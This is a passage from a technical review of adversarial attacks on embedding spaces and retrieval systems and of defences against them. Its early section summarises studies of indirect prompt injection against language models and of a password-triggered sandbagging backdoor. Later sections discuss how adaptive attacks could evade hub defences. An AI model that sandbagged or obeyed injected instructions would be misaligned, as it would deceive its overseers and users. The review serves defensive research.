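Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points by joining those within a certain distance of each other and increasing that distance. For example, the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate points at distance 0. At distance 1, the four sides join the points into one cluster and enclose a loop. At distance √2 (about 1.41), the diagonals appear. The usual construction, the Vietoris–Rips complex, fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its corners are joined, so the loop is filled in at this distance.

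A barcode records each of these features as a bar from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it vanishes. The square has three cluster bars from 0 to 1, a fourth that never ends because one cluster always remains, and one loop bar from 1 to 1.41. Long cluster bars mean the points are far apart, and a long loop bar means a hole stays open over a wide range of distances.

A barcode does not summarise the k-NN graph, because either can change without the other. Doubling every distance doubles the length of every bar but leaves every neighbour list the same. Swapping two embeddings changes their neighbour lists without affecting the barcode.

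A planted hub can affect both. In the earlier example of four unit vectors at right angles, three cluster bars end at 1.41. With a point added at the mean, four bars end at 0.87, so a hub at the centre shortens the bars and makes the data look more tightly packed.

### Language models given hidden instructions

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite change in attacks on six language models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each point was the activation vector of a prompt's last token in one layer, so each barcode described the relative positions of thousands of prompts.

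The main attack was indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a text that the model retrieves for a user. The data contained more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a retrieved text. In the poisoned examples, that text included a second task taken from a safety benchmark. For each layer, Fay and colleagues drew 64 clean and 64 poisoned samples of 4,096 activations each, then summarised each sample's barcode in 41 numbers.

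In all six models, the poisoned activations had longer cluster bars, so they were more spread out. They usually formed fewer loops, which appeared at larger distances and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this "topological compression" because the structure becomes simpler, although the points move apart.

In layer 16 of Mistral 7B, for example, the poisoned samples had about 155 fewer loops on average than the clean ones. Their loops appeared 0.24 later but lasted only 0.005 longer. Enlarging the whole cloud of points would also make loops appear later and last longer, but it would not change their number, so the fall in number is better evidence of a change in shape. However, this fall is less consistent than the change in the cluster bars. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, the poisoned samples had about 136 more loops than the clean ones, and in Llama 3 70B, the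 largest, the direction varied between layers.

A simple classifier that used the barcode summaries separated clean samples from poisoned ones perfectly in every layer tested. This result is less impressive than it sounds because each decision concerned a sample of 4,096 activations, not a single prompt, and small average differences are easy to detect in a sample that large. The samples must also have overlapped heavily, since 64 samples of 4,096 require about 262,000 draws, so many activations in the test samples were also in the training samples. An ordinary linear classifier was already 99.5% to 100% accurate on single activations from Mistral. Fay and colleagues say they aimed to explain the difference in geometry, not to build a better detector.

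The cause of the difference is still unclear. The poisoned prompts contained an extra task, often about a harmful subject, and adding varied subject matter could spread the activations out whether or not the model obeyed the instructions. Comparing these prompts with ones that contain harmless extra tasks of similar length and variety would help separate these effects.

Another measurement by Fay and colleagues suggests that an attack's success isn't what changes the geometry. For each prompt, they took the change in activation, found its 30 nearest neighbours, and calculated their variance along each principal direction. They then added up the variances along all but the strongest direction and divided the total by the variance along the strongest. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 would give a ratio of 0.5, and three equal variances would give 2.

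In the middle layers, this ratio was higher than for clean prompts both when the model carried out the injected instructions and when it ignored them, and lower when it refused them. A rise in the ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a successful attack from an ignored one. Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, a choice that may exaggerate the effect.

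The second attack was a backdoor that makes a model hide what it knows, a behaviour called sandbagging. Fay and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions on dangerous subjects badly unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama 3, the prompts without the password had fewer loops, and these appeared at larger distances, as with prompt injection. In Mistral's deeper layers, the loops appeared at larger distances for prompts with the password, with a difference of 14.6 in the last layer. Fay and colleagues conclude that both attacks share one signature, but the evidence for the backdoor comes from two models, and the Mistral results partly contradict that conclusion.

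Fay and colleagues also built a different kind of cloud, in which each point was a neuron and its two coordinates were the neuron's activations in successive layers. In Mistral, the total length of loop bars was greater for clean prompts in the early layers and for poisoned prompts after about layer 12. In Phi-3-mini, it was greater for clean prompts throughout. Shuffling the neurons removed the difference in Mistral, so the difference depended on how particular neurons changed from one layer to the next. This method describes how the model processes a prompt and does not measure which prompts are neighbours.

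### Loops within a single prompt

*The Shape of Vulnerability* (Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a student workshop, reports that features became less persistent after an attack in its own experiments. It presents this as agreeing with Fay and colleagues, but in their earlier study the loops that remained usually lasted longer.

The two studies measured different objects. Tsai and colleagues used the attention weights between tokens in six small models, including BERT and DistilGPT2. They defined the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention between them, averaged over both directions.

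| | Fay and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | one prompt | one token |
| Each barcode | thousands of prompts | a single prompt |
| Distance | between activation vectors | from attention weights |
| When loops appear under attack | usually at larger distances | at smaller distances |
| Number of loops under attack | usually fewer in total | more at the peak, for sandbagging |
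| Length of loop bars under attack | usually longer | shorter, at least for sandbagging |

The results neither contradict nor confirm each other because they concern different objects. Prompts can move apart in a model's activation space regardless of what happens to the links between words within any one prompt.

The attention result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the sandbagging prompts are longer. Tsai and colleagues made each one by adding a warning to the start of a restaurant or shop review, then compared it with the review alone. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so their average in a prompt of ℓ tokens is 1/ℓ. Adding 15 tokens to a 100-token review lowers the average from 0.0100 to 0.0087, even if the added words are harmless.

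The loops appear at distances of about 0.01. If distance were one minus attention, two tokens that close would have to attend to each other almost as strongly as any pair in the prompt. The paper's later, more detailed description of the procedure leaves out the subtraction, so Tsai and colleagues may have used the attention weights themselves as distances, which would put strongly linked tokens far apart. In that case, a longer prompt would tend to produce earlier and shorter loops. A modest increase in length could then explain the 15% shift in the peak in the number of loops, from about 0.013 to 0.011.

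This objection applies less to the code-injection test, because the safe prompt in the paper's example also had a prefix, "Write secure code for:". But neither test shows what happens when an attack succeeds. Most of the six models don't generate answers, and the paper describes its sample outputs as illustrative. The experiment is best read as showing a correlation between a prompt's wording and its attention pattern.

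### Displacement and accuracy in 48 small networks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, followed the same images before and after an attack, which comes much closer to measuring neighbourhoods. They trained 48 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Three learned only from unaltered images, while the other 45 had adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images that an attack has altered. The 45 covered three attacks, five perturbation sizes and three random starting points.

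The first measure was how far an image's representation moved, divided by the median distance between two unaltered images. The second was how much the distribution of all the altered representations differed from that of the originals. The third, called recovery, was whether an altered image's ten nearest neighbours among the unaltered images included its own original. Recovery is more forgiving than neighbourhood overlap, since an image can keep its original nearby while its other neighbours change.

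All three attacks take a single step based on the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full limit ε. The L2 attack gives the whole change a fixed length. The attack that Ismalej and colleagues call L∞ changes the most sensitive pixel by ε and the others by less. Their results below are for the second-largest perturbation size, where ε was 16/255 for FGSM and L∞.

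| Training | Accuracy lost under the attack used in training | Accuracy under FGSM | Displacement under FGSM (× 1,000, before scaling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.6 points | 72.1% | 4.36 |
| L2 | 22.0 points | 68.4% | 5.05 |
| L∞ | 8.9 points | 53.1% | 6.01 |
| Unaltered images only | – | 29.6% | 8.16 |

Ismalej and colleagues stress that defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and geometry. The L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy under the attack they were trained against, but across all three attacks their representations moved the furthest of any defended networks and had the lowest recovery.

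However, the attacks were very unequal in strength. At this size, the average L∞ perturbation had an L2 length of 0.32, compared with 1.33 for FGSM, and it reduced the accuracy of even the undefended networks by only 12.7 percentage points. When all the networks were attacked with FGSM, they ranked in the same order by accuracy and by displacement. Ismalej and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the unequal attacks, and the table suggests that these explain most of it.

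The recovery figures also depend heavily on the space used to count neighbours. The networks' last hidden layer had 64 dimensions, but the main results use M-PHATE, which reduces these to three. For the undefended networks under FGSM, recovery was 87.4% in the original 64 dimensions and 24.7% in three, so most of the apparent loss of neighbours came from the reduction. M-PHATE also links each altered image to its original before it calculates the positions, with a strength that depends on how far the image moved compared with the average for that network. The original 64 dimensions are therefore a safer basis for claims about neighbours.

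Adversarial training reshaped the representations. At the second-largest perturbation size, FGSM training reduced the median distance between unaltered images from 31.0 to 23.1 in the original space, while L∞ training reduced it only to 29.7. In the three-dimensional space, attacks moved no defended network's representations further, on average, than those of the undefended networks.

Training didn't reduce displacement and loss of accuracy in proportion. At the largest perturbation size, FGSM training halved the relative displacement under FGSM, from 0.414 to 0.206, and cut the loss of accuracy by 62%, from 85.6 to 32.6 points. L∞ training reduced the displacement by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%, so a representation can evidently move less and still cross the boundary between two classes.

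Ismalej and colleagues compared rankings but did not test how well geometry predicts robustness. All three measures also require the altered images, and anyone who has those can measure accuracy on them directly. A useful predictor would need to use only the unaltered images, or use the results of a weak attack to forecast those of a stronger one. Intervening through adversarial training can't show that geometry caused the improvement in robustness, because the training changes the weights, representations and class boundaries together.

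### Features that share directions

One proposed cause of adversarial vulnerability is superposition, in which a network represents more features (such as "in French" or "has wheels") than it has dimensions, and so has to give some of them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a small network's vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

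Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, developed this into a theory of which attacks work. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one, so that the representation is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads the strength of feature j from

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers every feature except j. The first term is the true strength and the sum is interference. If all the directions are at right angles, the interference is zero.

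For example, let feature A point along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (−0.8, 0.6). An input has strengths of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. The network reads 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so it correctly chooses A. If an attacker adds 0.2 of C, the reading for A falls to 0.84 and the reading for B rises to 0.92. The network now chooses B, although A is still the strongest feature and the attacker did not change the strength of A or B.

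On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so interference stays small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that a network can learn to suppress small false readings, but only while their total stays limited. An attacker can choose many small changes whose interference adds up in the same direction. For example, if an attacker changes fifty features by 0.2 each, and each overlaps with the target feature by 0.05, the target's reading shifts by 0.5.

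Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on small linear networks. Each network received evidence for k classes, compressed it into m dimensions, and had to identify the class with the most evidence. Because this rule is simple, they could recalculate the right answer after every attack and count only attacks that left that answer unchanged.

They proved that the most efficient perturbation of a given L2 length for raising class t above class s is proportional to

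Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions in which the network reads the two classes. In the example above, turning A into B this way changes the evidence for A, B and C in the ratio −1 : 1 : 1.4. The biggest change is to C, which looks irrelevant.

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This shows that the attacks use the interference, but it would be hard for a gradient attack on this network to do anything very different. In a linear network, the formula gives the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and the attack follows a closely related gradient.

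The interventions are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. Adding classes also makes the task harder, so this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of superposition. In a cleaner third test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

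They also varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data, to see when attacks transfer. With independent inputs, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes appeared together in pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. Correlations that linked all the classes in a ring produced almost the same arrangement every time, and 98% of attacks transferred. The arrangements could still differ by a rotation, but a rotation preserves every angle, so it leaves the best attack unchanged. It would also leave every neighbour list unchanged.

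For photographs, most of the evidence comes from using representation geometry to predict the effects of attacks. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the classification step. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

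On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Dimension alone may explain part of this trend, because a representation confined to a plane has few ways to move from one class to another. The two-dimensional network was also much less accurate before any attack, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

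Widening the layer stopped attacks on the toy network but not on the photograph classifiers. The figure of 0.16 is an average over successful attacks, so attacks still worked when the class directions barely predicted their side effects. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability but not necessary for it. In another test, they removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights. The representations then filled 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so weight decay can create the same kind of interference without a designed bottleneck.

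The account probably has some relevance to search, although Stevinson and colleagues measured classes rather than neighbour lists. A classifier compares a representation with one direction per class, much as a search engine compares a query with stored vectors. A large database has more vectors than dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and moving a query towards one entry also changes its similarity to many others.

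### Hyperbolic embeddings

Some encoders place their embeddings in hyperbolic space, which is curved so that there is much more room far from the centre. This suits hierarchies, with general concepts near the centre and the many specific ones further out. In one common version, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between u and v is

arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))).

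Two points 0.14 apart in a straight line have a hyperbolic distance of 0.28 if both are 0.1 from the centre, but 1.38 if both are 0.9 from it. The same movement could therefore affect neighbours very differently in different parts of the space.

Jo, Yang and Kim (2025), in *Angular Gradient Sign Method*, studied which direction of movement in a representation harms a hyperbolic image classifier. They attacked the classifier with FGSM and split the resulting shift in each representation into a radial part, towards or away from the centre, and an angular part at right angles to it. Their new attack then computes a second gradient to find the change to the image that most increases the angular part.

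| Condition (CIFAR-100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 53.44% |
| Radial part of the FGSM shift only | 53.44% |
| Angular part of the FGSM shift only | 25.56% |
| FGSM | 19.67% |
| Angular attack | 13.93% |

The two partial shifts intervene on the representation by changing it in one direction at a time. They show that the angular part causes nearly all the damage in this network. Jo and colleagues also report that their attack beats conventional ones in searches between images and captions.

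All five conditions use the same hyperbolic network, so these figures don't show that curvature matters. A flat network could give the same result. If its last layer is linear and has no bias terms, a radial shift multiplies every class score by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest. Similarly, in a search by cosine similarity, only an angular shift can change a ranking. Jo and colleagues also make the split in a flat space that touches the curved one at its centre, and the same calculation would work for any ordinary embedding. Testing the effect of curvature would require training a flat network on the same images to similar accuracy and attacking it in the same way.

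## Trials of defences that change the encoder or the similarity score

A plain similarity score compares one query with one stored item, so it doesn't show whether the item is also close to thousands of other queries. A defender can adjust the score to account for this, shift the stored vectors, alter images before encoding them, or train a new encoder.

### Query bank normalisation

*Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues, 2021) introduced a correction for natural hubs. The correction lowers the score of any item close to many typical queries.

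1. Collect a bank of N typical queries b₁, ..., b_N.
2. Calculate the similarity s(bᵢ, x) between every bank query and every stored item x.
3. When a new query q arrives, give each stored item the score

exp(20 s(q, x)) / Σᵢ exp(20 s(bᵢ, x)).

4. Rank by this score only if the item with the highest plain similarity to q also came first for at least one bank query. Otherwise, rank by plain similarity.

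Suppose a user searches for a skier. The collection contains a suitable photograph and a hub, and the bank has three queries.

| | Photograph | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the new query | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Similarities to the bank queries | 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 |
| Sum in the denominator | 405 | 8,943 |
| Corrected score | 2.70 | 0.33 |

The hub comes first by plain similarity, but the photograph wins after the correction.

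For any stored item, the corrected scores for all the bank queries add up to one. An ordinary photograph gets most of this total from the few queries that describe it. A universal hub gets it from the whole bank, so with 5,000 queries its score averages only 0.0002 per query. This limit applies however the attacker makes the hub, but only for queries that resemble those in the bank.

Taking logarithms and dividing by 20 gives the same ranking in a simpler form:

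s(q, x) − (1/20) log Σᵢ exp(20 s(bᵢ, x)).

The second term is a fixed penalty for each item. It is at least the item's similarity to the closest bank query, and it grows if many other bank queries are nearly as close. Having ten times as many equally close queries adds 0.115 to the penalty. This is large for ImageBind, where a hub's average similarity to the captions was only 0.08 higher than a typical correct image's.

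### What the bank has to contain

Bogolin and colleagues tested the correction on searches without an attacker. On MSR-VTT, in which captions retrieve videos, it raised the share of captions that returned the correct video first from 14.9% to 17.3% with a bank of 60,000 training captions. Using the test captions themselves as the bank gave 17.5%. The correction also reduced the skewness of the in-degrees, for example from 0.56 to 0.16 on MS COCO.

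The choice of bank queries mattered much more than having the exact queries users would send. The table shows how often the correct MSR-VTT video came first with different banks of 5,000 queries. "Always" means the system skipped the check in step 4.

| Source of the bank | Always corrected | Corrected after the check |
|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT training captions | 17.1% | 17.0% |
| MSVD, a similar video dataset | 16.4% | 16.7% |
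| LSMDC, descriptions of films | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| MSR-VTT captions that retrieve the fewest different videos | 12.3% | 14.9% |

Without the check, an unsuitable bank made the search worse than no correction did. The film descriptions retrieved only a small part of the video collection, so they revealed little about which other videos were hubs. With the check, accuracy stayed at the uncorrected 14.9%. The check evidently prevents harm by switching off the correction for most queries, which would also leave most hubs in place.

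### The trial on adversarial hubs

Zhang and colleagues applied the correction to ImageBind and MS COCO, using the hubs they had already made. They didn't redesign any hub to get around it, so none of these attacks was adaptive. They measured the share of captions that returned the hub.

| Hub | Captions | First, before and after | In the top ten, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | all | 85.1%, 0.0% | 99.0%, 12.2% |
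| Word | on its topic | 28.6%, 22.9% | 61.7%, 53.6% |
| Word | unrelated | 0.2%, 0.0% | 0.7%, 0.3% |
| Cluster | on its topic | 100%, 95.3% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Cluster | unrelated | 8.6%, 0.1% | 18.4%, 7.6% |

Under attack, the correction kept the universal hub out of first place and raised the share of captions for which the correct image ranked first from 10.9% to 49.7%. When the collection contained no hub, that share was 49.9% with the correction and 48.4% without it.

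The universal hub never came first, but it still reached the top five for 11.5% of captions, probably because of the check in step 4. The hub is the closest image to most bank queries, so few other images come first for any of them. When the image closest to a new query came first for no bank query, the system falls back on plain similarity, and the hub ranks just behind that image. Removing the check would prevent this, but Bogolin and colleagues' results show how much that could harm retrieval when the bank is poor.

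Zhang and colleagues explain that topic hubs survived because the queries they target differ from the typical queries in the bank. Suppose the hub in the earlier example has a similarity of 0.60 to queries about skiing and 0.20 to the three bank queries, which are about other topics. Its corrected score for the new query is then about 994, far above the photograph's 2.70. Adding a single bank query about skiing would reduce the hub's score to about 1. The photograph would then rank above the hub, even if its own similarity to the added query were 0.30, which would reduce its score to 1.36.

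The correction affected the cluster hubs mostly on unrelated captions, which mattered least to the attacker. A typical hub still came first for about 24 of the 25 captions in an average cluster, while the number of unrelated captions for which it came first fell from about 2,150 to about 25. The hub became much more selective, which could make it harder to notice.

An attacker who knew about the correction could choose topics the bank was unlikely to cover. The attacker could also plant a separate hub for each topic, since each item has its own total of one, divided across the bank. Zhang and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to do better but leave them for future work.

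### Cheaper corrections and delayed updates

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only the bank queries nearest to the stored items, which makes the correction over 100 times faster. The same universal hub, again not adapted to the defence, came first for 3.3% of captions and reached the top ten for 45.2%. They attribute the gap to differences between the selected bank queries and the queries that users send.

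The number of queries may also matter. A universal hub stands out because it is close to very many queries, rather than exceptionally close to a few. If 5,000 bank queries were all equally close to the hub, using only ten of them would lower its penalty in the logarithmic formula by 0.31, which is about the average similarity between an image and its own caption on ImageBind. The version that needs less compute may use a different formula, but any method that uses only a few queries per item loses some information about how many queries the item is close to.

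Delayed updates are a more serious weakness. A newly uploaded hub isn't yet on the list of items that came first for a bank query, so the check switches the correction off whenever the hub is closest to a user's query. Until the next update, the universal hub would still come first for about 85% of captions. The main trial avoided this by recalculating everything after adding the hub, which Zhang and colleagues consider too much computation for a large system that changes constantly.

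This may take less computation than they suggest. Adding an image doesn't change the similarities between the existing images and the bank, so the system only has to compare the new image with each bank query, store the sum for the new image's denominator, and check whether the image has become any bank query's closest match. With a bank of 60,000 queries, this takes 60,000 similarity calculations per upload. The system has to recalculate everything when the encoder or the bank changes, and with a bank of millions of queries, even a single upload would take a lot of computation. Bogolin and colleagues found that a few thousand queries gave strong results against natural hubs, but a bank of that size could easily miss the narrow topics that an attacker might choose.

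### Moving the centre of the vectors

Other corrections change the vectors themselves. Li and colleagues tested three of them against the Black-Hole Attack, using Contriever embeddings and exact search. Z-score normalisation usually subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. Centred L2 normalisation subtracts the mean of all the vectors from each vector, then scales each result to length one. The third method, noHub, calculates new positions on a sphere to spread the vectors evenly while preserving their similarities.

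Each cell gives MO@10, the average share of the top ten taken by planted vectors, followed by Recall@10.

| Correction | HotpotQA | MSMARCO | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 83.1%, 85.8% | 65.4%, 89.7% | 68.7%, 87.5% |
| Centred L2 | 1.7%, 58.7% | 12.3%, 76.7% | 10.0%, 66.8% |
| noHub | 0.7%, 5.5% | 13.9%, 11.4% | 47.3%, 10.4% |

Z-score normalisation preserved most of the search results but gave no protection. Li and colleagues don't say which version of the attack they used. If it was the main one, with access to the whole database, Z-score normalisation made the attack stronger on all three datasets, where MO@10 without any correction was 77.0%, 54.9% and 52.9%. This is geometrically plausible, because subtracting a vector's own average removes only the part that is the same in every coordinate. If the stored vectors share some other direction, they keep it, and a vector planted in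 that direction remains central.

Centring subtracts the database mean from every vector, which removes the direction they share. If an attacker plants a vector very close to that mean, only the tiny random difference between the two remains. Scaling this remainder to length one gives a vector in an arbitrary direction, which in hundreds of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost every other vector, so the attacker no longer gains from planting near the mean.

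The Black-Hole Attack, however, plants vectors at the centres of clusters, which lie some distance from the overall mean. Centring can still help against these vectors, as a simple model shows. In this model, every document vector has length one and is the sum of four independent parts at right angles to each other. A part common to all documents contributes 40% of the squared length, a part common to the document's cluster 10%, a part shared with its nearest neighbour 20%, and a part of its own 30%.

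| | Cosine with the nearest genuine neighbour | Cosine with the centre of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Before centring | 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.70 | √(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.71 |
| After centring | (0.10 + 0.20)/0.60 = 0.50 | √(0.10/0.60) = 0.41 |

Before centring, the planted vector scores slightly higher than the genuine neighbour because it contains the common part without the distracting detail. After centring, the detail that the two genuine documents share counts for more, and the planted vector scores lower than the genuine neighbour. The proportions in this model are fairly realistic, since a vector planted at the database mean would have an average advantage before centring of √0.40 − 0.40, or about 0.23, close to what Li and colleagues measured on real text encoders.

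The model also suggests that an adaptive attack could defeat centring. If the clusters were small enough to capture the part that nearest neighbours share, the centre's cosine after centring would be √(0.30/0.60), or 0.71, and the planted vector would outrank the true neighbours again. The attacker would have to plant many more vectors, because there would be more clusters to cover. Li and colleagues report no attack adapted to any of the three corrections, so the low MO@10 under centring was measured against an attacker who doesn't know that centring is used.

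The effect on ordinary searches is harder to judge, because Li and colleagues don't define Recall@10 for this trial. It may be the share of the original top ten that survives the correction in a clean database. It can't be the share that survives in the poisoned database, since planted vectors took 83.1% of the places on HotpotQA under Z-score normalisation. Subtracting the mean, like any shared shift, can change the cosine ranking. If Recall@10 was measured in a clean database, a score of 58.7% would mean that centring replaced about four of the ten results, but the replacements could be equally relevant. A fair measure of the harm would count relevant documents before and after the correction.

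noHub very probably does real damage, since hardly any of the expected results remain. It was also unreliable on NQ, where planted vectors kept 47.3% of the places. Spreading the vectors evenly should remove hubs in theory. But the inventors of noHub designed it for few-shot learning, in which a model classifies items from a handful of labelled examples, and preserving the neighbours of millions of documents is a much harder problem.

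### Transforming images before encoding them

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so a defender can compress, blur or distort an uploaded image before encoding it. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, flips, and changes of position and perspective. In ordinary text-to-image searches on MS COCO, these transformations reduced the share of searches that ranked the correct image first by an average of 14.1% across the encoders. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy. An average loss would lower ImageBind's accuracy from 48.4% to about 34% in the first case and 42% in the second.

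An adaptive version of the attack included the transformations in the optimisation, so the attacker looked for a perturbation that kept the image's embedding close to the captions' centre even after the image was transformed. The resulting hub came first for 24.6% of captions on ImageBind, compared with 85.1% for the original attack on an undefended system.

The defence therefore weakened the attack, but a single image could still rank first for about 6,150 captions, some 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the original hubs worked after the transformations, so it isn't clear how much the attacker gained by adapting. A larger perturbation or a longer optimisation might also restore some of the attack's strength. Unlike query bank normalisation, this defence makes searches worse even when nobody is attacking.

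### Training a ranking model without collapsing it

Adversarial training tries to make the encoder itself more stable by training it on altered images. Zhou and colleagues found that the standard method for classifiers can destroy a ranking model. Their models learn from triplets, each consisting of a query image, a matching image and a non-matching one. The loss for a triplet is

[0.2 + d(query, match) − d(query, non-match)]₊,

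so the model tries to place the non-matching image at least 0.2 further away than the matching one.

If the distances are 0.3 to the match and 0.9 to the non-match, the loss is zero. If an attack reverses the two distances, the loss rises to 0.8. The model could reduce it to 0.2 by giving every image the same embedding, because both distances would then be zero. No perturbation could move such an embedding, but the model would be useless for search. When the altered training images are too difficult, this collapse can be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

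Zhou and colleagues' earlier defence, Embedding-Shifted Triplet (EST), alters each training image to move its embedding as far as possible from its original position. The direction is arbitrary, so the change may turn a difficult triplet into an easy one or push an image towards an unrelated group. Training did not collapse, but it was slow, and the resulting model performed poorly on ordinary images.

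Their newer defence, Anti-Collapse Triplet (ACT), alters the matching and non-matching images to bring their embeddings together, then trains the model to separate them. The strongest possible attack makes the two embeddings coincide, so they are equally far from the query and the loss is exactly 0.2. A collapsed model would have the same loss, so the model can no longer easily reduce its loss by collapsing.

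The Empirical Robustness Score was introduced to compare defences. It averages ten results, scaled from 0 to 100. The attacks raise or lower an item's rank, move a query towards an unrelated image, move its embedding as far as possible, bring items of the wrong class to the top, or push the original nearest neighbour out of the top four. They were adaptive in the sense that the attacker had full access to the defended model and ran 32 steps of projected gradient descent against it, but they used the same perturbation limit as training, which was 77/255 for digits and clothing and 8/255 for photographs.

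Each cell in the table gives the results for no defence, EST and ACT. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered queries whose nearest image has the correct class.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robustness score | Original nearest neighbour stays in the top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.0%, 98.3%, 98.6% | 13.3, 40.5, 78.6 | 0%, 0%, 1.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 87.6%, 78.6%, 79.4% | 4.5, 36.4, 67.7 | 0%, 0%, 0.5% |
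| CUB birds | 53.9%, 8.5%, 27.5% | 3.8, 5.3, 33.9 | 0%, 0%, 1.0% |
| CARS196 cars | 62.5%, 30.7%, 43.4% | 3.6, 7.3, 38.6 | 0%, 0%, 1.6% |
| Stanford Online Products | 62.9%, 46.0%, 47.5% | 4.0, 31.7, 50.8 | 0%, 3.8%, 15.3% |

ACT was much more robust than EST and usually lost less accuracy, but it still lost a lot on photographs, including almost half its accuracy on birds. The test images of birds and cars belonged to classes that the models hadn't seen in training, as is usual for a search engine that receives new kinds of item.

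ACT greatly reduced how far an attacker could move an image in the rankings. On the product photographs, an attacker who altered a stored image to raise it for one query moved it from halfway down the list to the top 0.1% without a defence, but only to the top 24.1% with ACT. An attacker who altered a highly ranked image to lower it could push it to 99.3% of the way down the list without a defence, but only to 10.5% with ACT.

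The last column of the table is the closest of these measures to neighbourhood overlap, and its results are much worse. Despite a robustness score of 78.6 on the digits, an attacker could still push the original nearest neighbour out of the top four 98.9% of the time. Under the attack that moves embeddings as far as possible, the nearest image still had the correct class for 93.2% of the altered digits. Training can therefore keep an image among others of its class without preserving its individual neighbours. This may be enough for a system that only needs to recognise digits, but not for one that must return a particular record.

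### When small movements are misleading

An attack that moves an embedding only slightly can still change its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues directly penalised the largest movement an attack could cause in the training loss. On the clothing pictures, this reduced the average movement to 0.022, compared with 0.450 for ACT. But the overall robustness score was 59.0, compared with 67.7 for ACT, and clean accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 79.4%.

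Another of their measurements suggests why. When they altered a query to resemble a random image, the average cosine similarity between the two was 0.964 for this model and 0.216 for ACT. For vectors of length one, a similarity of 0.964 corresponds to a distance of about 0.27. The attack could move the query by only about 0.022, so most random pairs must already have been about that close before the attack. The model had partly collapsed, with the embeddings of different images lying close together. Its embeddings moved less than those of ACT, but they also had less distance to cover to reach other images.

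The movement therefore has to be compared with the distances between embeddings. The safe radius derived from the triangle inequality also depends on these distances, because it is set by the difference between the query's distances to the k-th neighbour and to the next one. If an encoder halves every distance and every movement, the neighbour lists are no more stable than before.

### Could training prevent adversarial hubs?

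Adversarial training could still help against hubs, because an attacker has to move an ordinary image's embedding a long way to reach the centre of the captions. On ImageBind, a random image starts about 88° from that centre. ACT limited the average movement of product photographs to 0.532, or about 31° for unit vectors. If ImageBind had the same limit, an attacker could bring the image to about 57° from the centre. Its average similarity to the captions would then be about 0.25, below the 0.31 of a typical correct image, so it would probably be a much weaker universal hub.

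This calculation is rough because ACT's figure comes from a smaller encoder and a pixel limit of 8/255, half the one used to make the hubs, and because training ImageBind this way would also change the captions' positions and all the similarities. Zhang and colleagues discuss adversarial training but don't test it on their hubs. They doubt that it would scale to large encoders and detailed photographs, since it has mostly succeeded with small models and simple datasets.

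Making a search encoder resistant to attack also involves a more basic difficulty, because the encoder has to respond to small differences to tell similar products apart, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. A classifier's labels show which images should be treated alike, but a search engine has no equally clear rule for how close any two items should be. This makes it harder to specify which movements in the embedding space the training should prevent.

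## Trials of defences that detect and remove planted entries

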